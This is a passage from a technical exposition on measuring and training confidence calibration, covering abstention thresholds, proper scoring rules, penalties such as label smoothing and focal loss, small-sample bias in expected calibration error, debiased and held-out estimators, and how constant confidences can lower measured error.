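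An alternative is to have a separate program withhold any answer for which the model's confidence is below t. Wang and colleagues found that this raised the score of all ten models they list for HLE, a benchmark of very hard questions. With scores rescaled to be comparable and averaged over deductions of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten scores remained negative, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The method also relies on well-calibrated confidences. Moon recalibrated P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, and applied the external threshold to it. This clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5 when he fitted the correction on the same kind of questions as the test, but did worse than that line at t = 0.75 when he fitted it on one question set and applied it to another.

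### What a single threshold can show

The three reporters from the running example show how little we can learn from one threshold. The table gives each reporter's expected score on the 100 questions if it answers only when its confidence is above t.

| Threshold t | Deduction | Honest | Constant | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
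| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

At t = 0.4, all three reporters answer every question and get the same score. At t = 0.6, the constant reporter (0.7 on every answer) and the overconfident reporter (0.99 and 0.8) still answer every question, but the honest reporter skips the 0.5 questions. At t = 0.95, the honest and constant reporters answer none.

The decision to answer shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. With t = 0.75, a model that believes an answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct gets the same score whether it acts on a confidence of 0.76, 0.9 or 0.99. The rule is proper in the sense of the previous section but not strictly proper. Training on a single threshold can teach a model to sort its answers into two groups, but it doesn't reward accurate confidence values within each group.

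### A charge added to the Brier score

A developer who wants stated probabilities and fewer confident errors might keep the Brier score and add a charge for confidence in wrong answers. Let the charge be λq, where q is the stated confidence and λ (lambda) sets its size. A wrong answer with confidence 0.9 then costs 0.81 + 0.9λ, and correct answers cost the same as before. For a model with belief p,

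expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² + λ(1 − p)q

The slope of this in q is 2(q − p) + λ(1 − p). Setting it to zero gives the best report:

q = p − λ(1 − p)/2

If this is negative, the best report is 0. With λ = 0.2 that happens only for beliefs below about 0.09.

So the charge makes it best to understate, and by more when the model is less sure. With λ = 0.2 a model in the running example does best by reporting 0.89 on the questions where its chance is 0.9, and 0.45 where it is 0.5. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.05, and the true ECE is their average, 0.03. In general, as long as no report hits zero, the average of λ(1 − p)/2 over all questions is

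true ECE = λ(1 − accuracy)/2

A perfectly informed model trained to the optimum of this loss is therefore miscalibrated, and more so on harder questions. The Brier score rises only from 0.17 to 0.1713, so a developer who tracked only that score could easily miss the miscalibration.

The miscalibration is reversible in this case. Higher beliefs still lead to higher reports, so AUROC is unchanged, and anyone who knows λ can recover the belief as p = (q + λ/2)/(1 + λ/2). With λ = 0.2, a report of 0.45 becomes 0.55/1.1 = 0.5.

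A penalty with a cutoff does more harm. Suppose a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.8 or higher adds 0.2 to the Brier score. For a model with a belief of 0.9, reporting 0.9 adds an expected penalty of 0.02. Reporting 0.79 instead avoids the penalty and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.012. Reporting just under 0.8 is likewise better for every belief between 0.8 and about 0.92, so all of these answers end up with nearly the same confidence and no later correction can separate them.

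### When the charge can still help

The calculation assumes that p is the actual chance of being correct. A model's p may be too high, for instance because it has partly memorized its training questions and is right more often on them than on new ones. The penalty lowers the confidence the model reports, and the two errors can partly cancel.

Suppose the overconfident reporter answers two equally common kinds of question. In training it is right 99 percent of the time on one kind and 80 percent on the other, but on new questions it is right only 90 and 50 percent of the time. Under the plain Brier score it learns to report 0.99 and 0.8, so its true ECE on new questions is 0.195. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.2 lowers the reports only to 0.989 and 0.78, and the ECE to about 0.185. The effect is small because the penalty depends on how often the reporter is wrong in training, which is seldom.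 With λ = 3 the reports fall to 0.975 and 0.5, and the ECE to about 0.04.

But λ = 3 would badly miscalibrate a model that already has the right probabilities. Its best reports would be 0.75 and 0, with a true ECE of 0.325. The right λ depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be, which varies between models and subjects and may change during training. Anyone choosing λ has to measure that overconfidence on fresh questions, and could use the same measurements to correct the confidences directly.

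### Label smoothing, entropy penalties and focal loss

Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, makes a similar change to the log loss. It replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 in the training data with slightly less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. With these values, a model with belief p minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.05 + 0.9p.

An entropy penalty, which Pereyra and colleagues studied in 2017, subtracts a multiple β of the entropy of the model's own report from the loss. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so this pays the model for being less certain. The best report solves

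q + β q(1 − q) ln(q/(1 − q)) = p

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for object detection, multiplies the log loss by (1 − probability given to the actual outcome)^γ. It was meant to keep easy examples from dominating training by shrinking the loss on examples the model already gets right with high probability. As a side effect, raising that probability from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the loss only slightly.

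The table shows the best reports for the two groups of questions in the running example.

| Change to the loss | Report when p = 0.9 | Report when p = 0.5 | True ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score plus 0.2q on wrong answers | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Log loss with labels of 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Log loss with entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

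The last three changes pull reported confidences toward 0.5 from either side, whereas the penalty for wrong answers pulls them toward 0. With the smoothed labels above, a model with a belief of 0.2 should report 0.23. The three changes are therefore a poor fit for a language model on hard questions, because many of its answers are less than 50% likely to be correct and the changes raise confidences that should be low.

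None of these losses has its optimum at the honest report (except at 0.5, and at 0 and 1 for some of them). They can still improve calibration in practice, for the same reason as the charge does. Mukhoti and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers trained with focal loss were better calibrated than those trained with the ordinary log loss. The ordinary loss had made the networks overconfident on new images, and focal loss reduced this overconfidence.

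### Putting ECE into the training loss

Developers who want to lower the ECE they report can train on a smoothed version of it. Training needs a loss that changes smoothly, but binned ECE jumps when a confidence crosses the edge of a bin. The usual remedy is to let each answer count partly toward several neighboring bins, with weights that change gradually as its confidence changes. The developer then adds a multiple of this smoothed ECE to the Brier or log loss.

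Adding a multiple of ECE to the Brier score has one advantage over adding a penalty for wrong answers. Honest reports minimize the Brier score and have a true ECE of zero, so they also minimize the sum, whatever the multiple. The ECE term also penalizes small calibration gaps more heavily. A gap of 0.05 adds 0.05 to ECE but only 0.0025 to the Brier score.

Adding a multiple of ECE to the Brier score becomes a problem when a model can't report the true accuracy of each group. Suppose it can either report 0.95 and 0.55 on the two groups, each 0.05 too high, or report 0.7 on everything. The first choice has a Brier score of 0.1725 and an ECE of 0.05, and the second has a Brier score of 0.21 and an ECE of 0. If the multiple is above 0.75, the second choice has the lower total. The ECE term then favors perfectly calibrated reports that no longer show which answers to trust.

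Training also uses small batches of examples rather than the whole population. Suppose a batch contains five answers, each with a 0.9 chance of being correct, all in one bin. All five are correct 59 percent of the time. The average gap between the stated confidence and the share correct is 0.118 if the model reports 0.9 and 0.100 if it reports 1. So the ECE term by itself rewards exaggerated confidence here, much as absolute error does, and with a single answer in the bin the two are identical. Larger batches and wider smoothing reduce this problem, but wide smoothing can hide real gaps by averaging overconfident answers with underconfident ones nearby.

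A low ECE on the training questions is also weak evidence of calibration on new questions if the model has memorized the answers. A model that gets every training question right with confidence 1 has a training ECE of zero, so the extra term has nothing left to correct.

### Proper rules that are harsher on confident errors

A strictly proper scoring rule can impose arbitrarily severe penalties for confident errors, and a model will still get its best expected score by reporting its actual belief. If that belief is 0.7, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises the expected Brier score by 0.04. The expected log score rises by 0.154 for a report of 0.9 and by 0.082 for a report of 0.5, so its penalty for the overconfident report is almost twice as large.

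The difference is larger at extreme confidence levels. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its log loss from 4.6 to 6.9, but its Brier loss only from 0.980 to 0.998. The log loss keeps growing as confidence approaches 1, while the Brier loss is already close to its maximum of 1.

This harshness does not by itself make a model underconfident. A model that can't tell the two groups of questions apart and must give one number for all 100 does best with 0.7 under either score. The harsher rule changes the average report only when the model can't control its report exactly. Suppose a model's chance of being correct is 0.9, but the number it writes is equally likely to be 0.08 too high or too low. Under the Brier score it should still aim for 0.9. Under the log score it should aim for about 0.86, because overshooting to 0.98 raises the expected penalty much more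 than undershooting to 0.82. Language models do give different numbers when asked the same question repeatedly, so this effect may be real, though small.

Under the log score, a single wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the average loss infinite. Developers usually prevent this by capping confidence, for example at 0.99, but the cap also removes any reward for distinguishing a 0.99 chance from a 0.999 one.

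The penalty λq on wrong answers can become part of a proper scoring rule if correct answers receive a matching penalty of λ(q − 1 − ln q). The expected total is then λ[p(q − 1 − ln q) + (1 − p)q]. Its derivative with respect to q is λ(1 − p/q), which is zero only at q = p. A correct answer with confidence 0.5 now receives a penalty of 0.193λ, and one with confidence 0.9 receives only 0.005λ. The original penalty distorts reports because it raises the penalty for confidence in wrong answers but not for doubt about correct ones.

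### From thresholds to the Brier score

The deduction with abstention becomes a strictly proper rule for stated probabilities when it is averaged over all thresholds.

Multiply the scores of the threshold rule by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining still earns 0. Now let the model state a confidence q, and let the grader count the answer as given at every threshold below q and as withheld at every threshold above it. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives

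if correct: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2

if wrong: −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2

Write y for the outcome, 1 or 0. Both lines are then equal to

½ [y − (q − y)²]

This average reward is half the difference between correctness and the Brier loss. The honest reporter averages ½(0.7 − 0.17) = 0.265 per question, the constant reporter 0.245, and the overconfident reporter about 0.240. Some of the single thresholds in the earlier table did not distinguish these three reporters, but the average over all thresholds does. Wu and colleagues derived the same reward, multiplied by two, and used it to train a model that states its confidence.

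The average above is the equal-weight case of Schervish's result from the previous section. Moon cites that result for the threshold score he uses. Wu and colleagues also tried the weights that produce the log score, cutting them off near 0 and 1 to keep the reward finite.

Scaling by 1 − t is also a choice of weights. If we instead average the rule as Kalai and colleagues first stated it, with the full deduction of t/(1 − t), a correct answer with confidence q scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). This rule is also strictly proper, and it comes closest to what people seem to want from a penalty for confident errors. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 loses 3.6 points, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, while a correct answer with very low confidence scores near 0 instead of 1. A model with a belief of 0.7 still does best by reporting 0.7, but reporting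 0.9 lowers its expected score by 0.130, nearly three times the 0.047 it loses by reporting 0.5.

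## Why measured calibration error stays above zero in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost always has a measured ECE above zero, because it gets slightly more or fewer answers right than expected by chance, and the formula counts a difference in either direction as a positive gap. The small-sample floor is the average measured ECE of such a model on a test of a given size. On a test of a few hundred questions, this floor is often as large as the miscalibration an evaluator is trying to measure.

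### The small-sample floor

If a perfectly calibrated model gives n_b answers in one bin, all with confidence p, each answer is correct with probability p. The share of correct answers therefore averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). For 20 answers with confidence 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.097. Over many tests, positive and negative gaps between accuracy and confidence cancel, but the average absolute gap stays above zero. For a normal distribution, it is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, which gives 0.077 here.

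Measured ECE averages these absolute gaps over the bins. With B bins of equal size and n answers in all,

floor ≈ 0.8 × √(B/n) × average of √(p(1 − p)) over the bins

Suppose ten equal-sized bins have confidences of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The average of √(p(1 − p)) is then 0.40, and the floor is almost exactly 1/√n.

| Questions | Answers per bin | Average measured ECE | Exceeded in 1 test out of 20 |
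|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Every row describes a model with a true ECE of zero. Halving the floor takes four times as many questions. The figures are normal approximations, but they are accurate even for fairly small bins. The exact binomial average is 0.069 for 200 questions and 0.19 for a test of only 30 questions (three per bin).

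The floor is lower when confidences are close to 0 or 1, because outcomes vary less there. It is also lower when the answers fall into fewer bins, so a model can reduce its measured ECE just by giving coarser confidences. The honest reporter from the running example fills two bins, with 50 answers each. Its chance gaps average 0.034 and 0.056, so its measured ECE averages 0.045.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the effect with realistic confidences. They fitted a smooth distribution to an image classifier's confidences, drew 200 confidences from it, and drew each outcome with probability equal to its confidence. Over a million repetitions, the usual estimate with 15 equally wide bins still showed large errors, even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. They used a variant of ECE that takes the square root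 of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. This variant has a higher floor than ordinary ECE, about 0.09 in the ten-bin example with 200 questions.

### Why the excess shrinks when the model is badly calibrated

Chance adds less to measured ECE when the model really is miscalibrated. If confidence is far above true accuracy, chance makes the measured gap too small in some samples and too large in others, and these errors cancel on average. They stop canceling only when measured accuracy can exceed confidence by chance, because ECE ignores the sign of the gap.

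The table shows this for a bin of 25 answers that each have a 0.5 chance of being correct. The standard deviation of the bin's accuracy is 0.1.

| True gap | Average measured gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.002 |

In a small test, the measured gap is almost the same whether the true gap is 0 or 0.05, so the test can barely distinguish good calibration from very good calibration. It can still show that a model is badly calibrated.

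Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) give an example in *The Confidence Trap* using WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. They took a language model's token probabilities for "he" and "she" as its confidence, and counted an answer as correct if it matched human judgments of which pronoun fits the gender stereotype. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they drew 100 random subsets at each of five sizes.

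| Sentences in the subset | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

Going from 500 sentences to 50 raises the DeepSeek model's mean ECE by only 0.023, because its gaps between confidence and accuracy are so large that chance rarely reverses them. By comparison, a perfectly calibrated model with the ten-bin spread of confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.14 on 50 questions. Small subsets do give less precise estimates, and a single subset of 50 could easily give 0.22 or 0.30.

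The last standard deviation is too small. Sabir and colleagues drew the subsets without replacement from only 771 sentences, so any two subsets of 500 share most of their sentences. With the standard correction for sampling from a finite set, the standard deviation for 500 fresh sentences would be about 0.013.

### Bins can also hide miscalibration

Binning produces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose half the answers in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.82 and are correct 72 percent of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are correct 98 percent of the time. Each group is off by 0.10, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the measured ECE, however many questions the test has.

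Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true error. This is because the absolute value of the average gap within a bin is at most the average of the absolute gaps, and the same holds for squared gaps. For any fixed set of bins, they also construct a case where the model's predictions are too high on half of each bin and too low on the other half, so that the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49.

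Real models are presumably less extreme, but Kumar and colleagues found signs of the problem in an image classifier. They recalibrated it by adjusting its confidences with a mapping fitted on other images, then measured its calibration error on 25,000 test images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least doubled with more bins. However, more bins also raise the small-sample floor, so an increase like this can come partly from sampling error unless the estimator corrects for chance.

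An evaluator therefore has to choose between the problems of too few bins and too many. With a single bin, measured ECE is the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, so nearly all miscalibration can cancel. If each answer has its own bin, measured ECE is the average absolute error, which is 0.34 even for the honest reporter.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put limits on both errors. For equally wide bins, the average distance between measured and true ECE is at most

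(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

L is the steepest slope of the curve that relates confidence to actual accuracy. The first term bounds the error from binning and falls as B grows, while the second bounds the sampling error and rises with B. For ten bins and 200 questions, the second term is 0.26, almost four times the floor in the earlier example, because it has to hold for any spread of confidences. The bound's rates are more useful than its values. The number of bins that minimizes the sum grows with the cube root of n, so if ten bins suit 1,000 questions, about 20 suit 8,000, and the bound only halves. Futami and Fujisawa point out that, because the two errors have opposite signs, the average measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ECE.

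Measured ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.699 to 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 0.701 to another 50, of which 30 are correct. Ten equally wide bins have an edge at 0.7, so the groups fall into different bins. Each gap is 0.101, and so is the measured ECE. If the lower confidence rises from 0.699 to 0.7005, both groups fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.70075 and an accuracy of 0.70. The measured ECE drops to 0.00075, although each group is still off by about 0.10.

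If a model uses only a few distinct confidences, as many prompts encourage by asking for a round percentage, the evaluator can eliminate binning error by giving each value its own bin. Measured accuracy in each bin will still differ from the stated confidence by chance, and it will be very noisy for values the model rarely uses.

### Subtracting the expected noise

If the actual accuracy at confidence c is a, the squared gap in a bin of n_b answers averages

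(a − c)² + a(1 − a)/n_b

The second term is the variance of the bin's accuracy. Meteorologists proposed in 2012 to estimate this term from the data and subtract it, and Kumar and colleagues brought the method to machine learning:

debiased squared error = Σ (n_b/n) × [(acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1)]

In the bin from the first section, 31 of 40 answers were correct and the average confidence was 0.86. The squared gap is 0.0072, and the correction is 0.775 × 0.225/39 = 0.0045. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0028, and taking the square root gives a corrected gap of 0.052, compared with a raw gap of 0.085. So well over half of the squared gap is about what chance alone would produce.

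The correction makes it practical to use more bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed to estimate the squared error within 50 percent is roughly proportional to the number of bins without the correction, but roughly proportional to the square root of the number of bins with it. Chance errors in the corrected terms can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel across bins.

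The corrected estimate can be negative. If 34 of the 40 answers had been correct, the squared gap would be 0.0001 and the corrected value about −0.003. People usually report zero in such cases, which brings back a little upward bias. The formula also fails for a bin with one answer, because it divides by n_b − 1. It doesn't correct binning error either, so opposite errors from two groups in the same bin still cancel.

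Another limit is that the method corrects the squared error, not ECE. Kumar and colleagues also suggest a correction for the absolute version, which does well in their experiments but has no guarantee. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of the absolute version can be unbiased for every model. The proof needs only a model that always gives 0.5. If its actual accuracy is θ, its true ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The average of any estimate computed from n graded answers is a sum of terms of the form θ^j(1 − θ)^(n−j), each multiplied by a constant. This sum is a polynomial in θ, so it is smooth and can't equal |θ − 0.5| everywhere, because |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5. The squared error can be corrected because (θ − 0.5)² is itself a polynomial.

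### Letting the data choose the bins

Equal-width bins work poorly for modern classifiers because most confidences are near 1, so the top bin holds most of the answers and the lower bins hold a handful each. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues simulated classifiers with realistic miscalibration on three image datasets and found that equal-mass bins gave less bias for every binned method they tried. They measured squared calibration error, but a benchmark by Berta and colleagues suggests the same for absolute calibration error.

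Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a "sweep" to set the number of bins. It tries two equal-mass bins, then three, then four, and so on, until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin. It then uses the last number of bins for which accuracy did not fall. The method assumes that a sensible model is never less accurate when it is more confident, so any such fall must come from chance.

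The choice of estimator can change practical decisions. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on ten image classifiers. The standard binned estimate led to the same choice of method as their best estimate of the true error for three of the classifiers, and the sweep did so for seven. That best estimate was itself an approximation, because it came from curves they had fitted to the data.

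For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimate with equal-mass bins had less bias than the sweep, so an evaluator would need to know roughly how well calibrated the model is to choose between them. The sweep also assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. If a language model is less accurate at 95 percent confidence than at 85 percent, the sweep treats the reversal as noise, stops at a few wide bins and may hide it by averaging.

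### Smooth ECE and distance from calibration

In the example with confidences of 0.699 and 0.701, if the actual accuracies are 40/50 and 30/50, the true ECE is 0.101. Raising the lower confidence by 0.002 would give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.701. Since 70 of them are correct, the true ECE would then drop to 0.001. Better bins cannot solve this problem because the jump is in the true ECE, not just in its estimate.

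Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure the distance from calibration instead, which is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because changing every confidence to 0.7 would calibrate the model perfectly. That seems a fair description for someone who reads both 0.699 and 0.701 as "about 70 percent". The distance doesn't reflect the large difference in accuracy between the two groups, but a user could hardly exploit such a small difference in confidence.

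Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, is a computable measure that stays consistent with this distance. It replaces the bins with a bell curve. At each point t between 0 and 1, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence, with the most weight on answers whose confidence is near t, and then adds up the absolute values:

smooth ECE = (1/n) ∫ |Σ K(t − c_i)(y_i − c_i)| dt

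K is the bell curve, c_i the confidence of answer i, and y_i its outcome. The method sets the curve's width equal to the resulting smooth ECE, so larger errors lead to wider smoothing. Smooth ECE changes gradually as confidences change. For the two groups at 0.699 and 0.701, it is about 0.009, much closer to the distance of 0.001 than to the ECE of 0.101.

Smoothing doesn't remove the floor, because the formula still takes absolute values of noisy averages. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average smooth ECE is about 0.05 on 200 questions and 0.024 on 2,000, under a normal approximation. These values are similar to the floor for binned ECE with ten bins. Smooth ECE is also a different quantity from true ECE, so readers can't compare a smooth ECE in one paper with a binned ECE in another.

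### Estimating on held-out answers

Measured calibration error stays above zero in small samples because the same answers determine both the direction and the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy. If a bin has a few lucky successes, the model looks underconfident there, and the formula counts the luck as error. Berta and colleagues avoid this by using one set of answers to determine the direction of each gap and a separate set to measure its size.

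Their method, V-ECE, starts from another way of writing true ECE. Let s be +1 at confidences where the model is underconfident and −1 where it is overconfident. Then

true ECE = average of s × (y − c)

where y is the outcome and c the confidence. At any given confidence, y − c averages to the actual accuracy minus the confidence, and multiplying by s makes that positive. An evaluator who knew the signs could estimate true ECE without bias by a simple average, with no bins.

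V-ECE estimates the signs from data. It splits the answers into five parts and fits a recalibration mapping on four of them. For each answer in the fifth part, s is +1 if the mapping would raise its confidence and −1 if it would lower it. V-ECE then averages s × (y − c) over that part, repeats the process for the other parts, and combines the results. Because the signs are chosen without using the held-out part, chance variation in its outcomes doesn't inflate the estimate on average. A wrong sign turns a positive contribution into a negative one, so the expected estimate is at most the true ECE.

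For the overconfident reporter (0.99 and 0.8 where the chances are 0.9 and 0.5), any reasonable mapping lowers both confidences, and the average result is the true value, 0.195. For the honest reporter, the signs are arbitrary and the average result is zero. If the signs come from a separate set of answers, the result on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 0.041 around zero. Roughly half the results are negative, and reporting those as zero raises the average to about 0.016, still well below the binned floor of 0.045.

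Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 classifiers with yes-or-no outcomes. To know the true error, they fitted a flexible model to each classifier's results, treated its curve as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. Most estimators that used the same outcomes for fitting and evaluation overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the held-out versions. The recommended version of V-ECE typically recovered 84 percent of the true error. Binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as V-ECE, but the version with equal-width bins was significantly worse.

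So V-ECE is not clearly better than good binning for this purpose. Its advantage is the direction of its error, which makes a clearly positive result unlikely to be an artifact of binning or of the floor. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because a small test may not contain enough answers to learn the signs. Berta and colleagues also found that the estimators that use the same answers twice were better at ranking models by absolute error. They tested classifiers on tabular data, such as bank and sensor records, where the typical true ECE was only 0.012. Verbalized confidence from language models often has much larger errors, so the choice of estimator should matter less there.

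### Bootstrap intervals near zero

Papers often report a bootstrap interval with an ECE. The evaluator draws n answers with replacement from the original n, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this many times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 such resamples for their 90 percent intervals.

The method works reasonably well when the true gaps are large, as in the WinoBias example, but breaks down when they are near zero. For the perfectly calibrated model with ten bins and 200 questions, chance has already moved each bin's accuracy away from its confidence in the original sample. Resampling uses these shifted accuracies as if they were the true ones and adds a second round of chance variation of about the same size. The variance of each gap doubles, so the average ECE rises by a factor of √2, from 0.07 in the original samples to 0.10 in the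 resamples. A typical 95 percent interval then runs from about 0.06 to 0.14, even though the model's true ECE is zero.

A resampling interval for calibration error can contain zero only if some resamples show no gap between confidence and accuracy, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration. A narrow interval doesn't mean the estimate is accurate either. Roelofs and colleagues observe that resampling can show how much an estimate varies, but its bias remains unknown.

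An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a model is overconfident can avoid this upward bias by reporting average confidence minus accuracy. This difference can be positive or negative, so it averages zero across samples for a calibrated model, and an ordinary confidence interval works. Like calibration error computed with a single bin, it misses overconfidence on some predictions that is canceled by underconfidence on others.

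### A simulation anyone can run

A more direct check is to simulate the measured ECE the model would get if its confidences were exactly right. This takes only the list of confidences and a few lines of code. For each answer, the code draws a simulated outcome that is correct with probability equal to the stated confidence. It then computes the ECE of the simulated outcomes, using the same bins as for the real ones, and repeats the whole process at least 1,000 times.

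The average of the simulated values is the small-sample floor for this set of confidences, and computing it doesn't require a normal approximation or equal-sized bins. If fewer than 5 percent of the simulated values are as high as the real ECE, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In the ten-bin example with 200 questions, a measured ECE of 0.09 would be unremarkable, but 0.15 would be strong evidence of miscalibration. With 2,000 questions, an ECE of 0.04 would be strong evidence too.

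It is better to report the floor next to the measured ECE than to subtract it, because subtraction overcorrects when the model is miscalibrated. In the earlier bin of 25 answers, a true gap of 0.20 gives an average measured gap of 0.202. Subtracting the floor of 0.080 would leave 0.122.

A model that passes the test may still be miscalibrated. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with known errors and allowed a false alarm rate of 5 percent. They needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. The sweep missed fewer miscalibrated models than the standard bins did, especially below 10,000 answers, but it had roughly the same limits. Many tests for language models have a few hundred questions, so a result of "no significant miscalibration" on one of them rules out only large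 errors.

The test can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. Running it with two or three sets of bins, chosen in advance, makes this somewhat less likely.

### Several answers to the same question

Evaluators often sample several answers to each question, which makes a test look larger than it is. A model that answers 200 questions ten times each produces 2,000 graded answers, but the ten answers to each question are not independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

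A standard formula from survey statistics gives the approximate size of the effect. If each question has m answers with similar confidence, and the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same question is ρ, then the variance of a bin's accuracy is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.6, the factor is 6.4, and the 2,000 answers are worth about 312 independent ones. The floor for the ten-bin model is then 0.057, compared with 0.022 for 2,000 independent answers. If ρ is 1, the extra answers add no information.

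The remedies above need to change when several answers share a question. A bootstrap should resample whole questions, each with all its answers. Held-out estimation should keep all the answers to a question in the same part, or the mapping can learn a sign from one answer and apply it to a near copy. In the simulation test, independent draws for every answer make the floor too low. The evaluator can instead draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each question and count an answer as correct if its confidence exceeds that number. Each answer is still correct with probability equal to its confidence, but answers to the same question are now right or wrong together as often as their confidences allow. The real floor should lie between the results of the two simulations. If the measured ECE also lies between them, the simplest solution is to keep one randomly chosen answer per question and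 run the ordinary test on those.

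## How calibration measures can be gamed, and measures that resist it

A reporter that uses fewer confidence levels has a lower small-sample floor, so it can improve its measured ECE by giving less information. In the running example, suppose each test draws its 100 questions at random from a large pool with equal shares of the two kinds. The honest reporter's measured ECE still averages 0.045, while the constant reporter (always 0.7) averages 0.037. Both have a true ECE of zero, so the difference is entirely due to sampling error.

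*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a calibration measure as truthful if forecasters get the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. This extends the idea of properness from a single answer to a whole test. Of the standard calibration measures the paper examined, only proper scores were truthful, and measured ECE was not.

### Why a single number beats honest confidences

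*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument. Suppose a model's chances of being correct are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over n questions, and an evaluator uses m bins. An honest reporter has about n/m answers in each bin, so chance moves each bin's accuracy by an amount of order √(m/n), and the measured ECE is of the same order. A reporter that always gives 0.5 has all n answers in one bin and an error of order 1/√n. The honest reporter's measured ECE is therefore higher by a factor of roughly √m, regardless of the test's size. In the earlier example with ten bins and 200 questions, the honest reporter averages a measured ECE of 0.071 and the constant one 0.028.

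The problem is worse without bins. If the chances vary continuously between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest reporter never gives the same confidence twice. Each answer is then compared only with its own outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured ECE is at least 1/3 however large the test is.

A miscalibrated reporter can also get a lower measured ECE than the honest one. In the running example, always reporting 0.72 gives a true ECE of 0.02 and an average measured ECE of only 0.040 on 100 questions.

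These are averages, but Hartline and colleagues prove that for every possible set of outcomes, a reporter that replaces all its confidences with their average never increases its measured ECE. Measured ECE is the sum of the absolute values of the bins' total errors, divided by n. With a single confidence, errors in opposite directions cancel before the absolute value is taken. This can't increase measured ECE, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. In the earlier test with 43 and 27 correct answers, the honest reporter's measured ECE was 0.04. The constant reporter's confidences add up to 70, which matches the 70 correct answers, so its measured ECE is 0.

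The result also covers versions of ECE with squares or higher powers, the distance from calibration, and the smooth calibration error, so making a measure continuous doesn't make it truthful. The smooth calibration error is the largest average error that any weighting of the answers can give, where the weights lie between −1 and 1 and change only gradually with confidence.

The debiased squared error subtracts the expected noise, which removes most of the constant reporter's advantage. Both reporters then average zero on randomly drawn questions, so the measure still doesn't favor the informative confidences. If the test always contains exactly 50 questions of each kind, the constant reporter keeps a slight advantage, averaging −0.0004.

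A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the lowest measured ECE will tend to favor prompts that produce only a few distinct confidences, even without intending to game the measure.

### Squaring the summed errors

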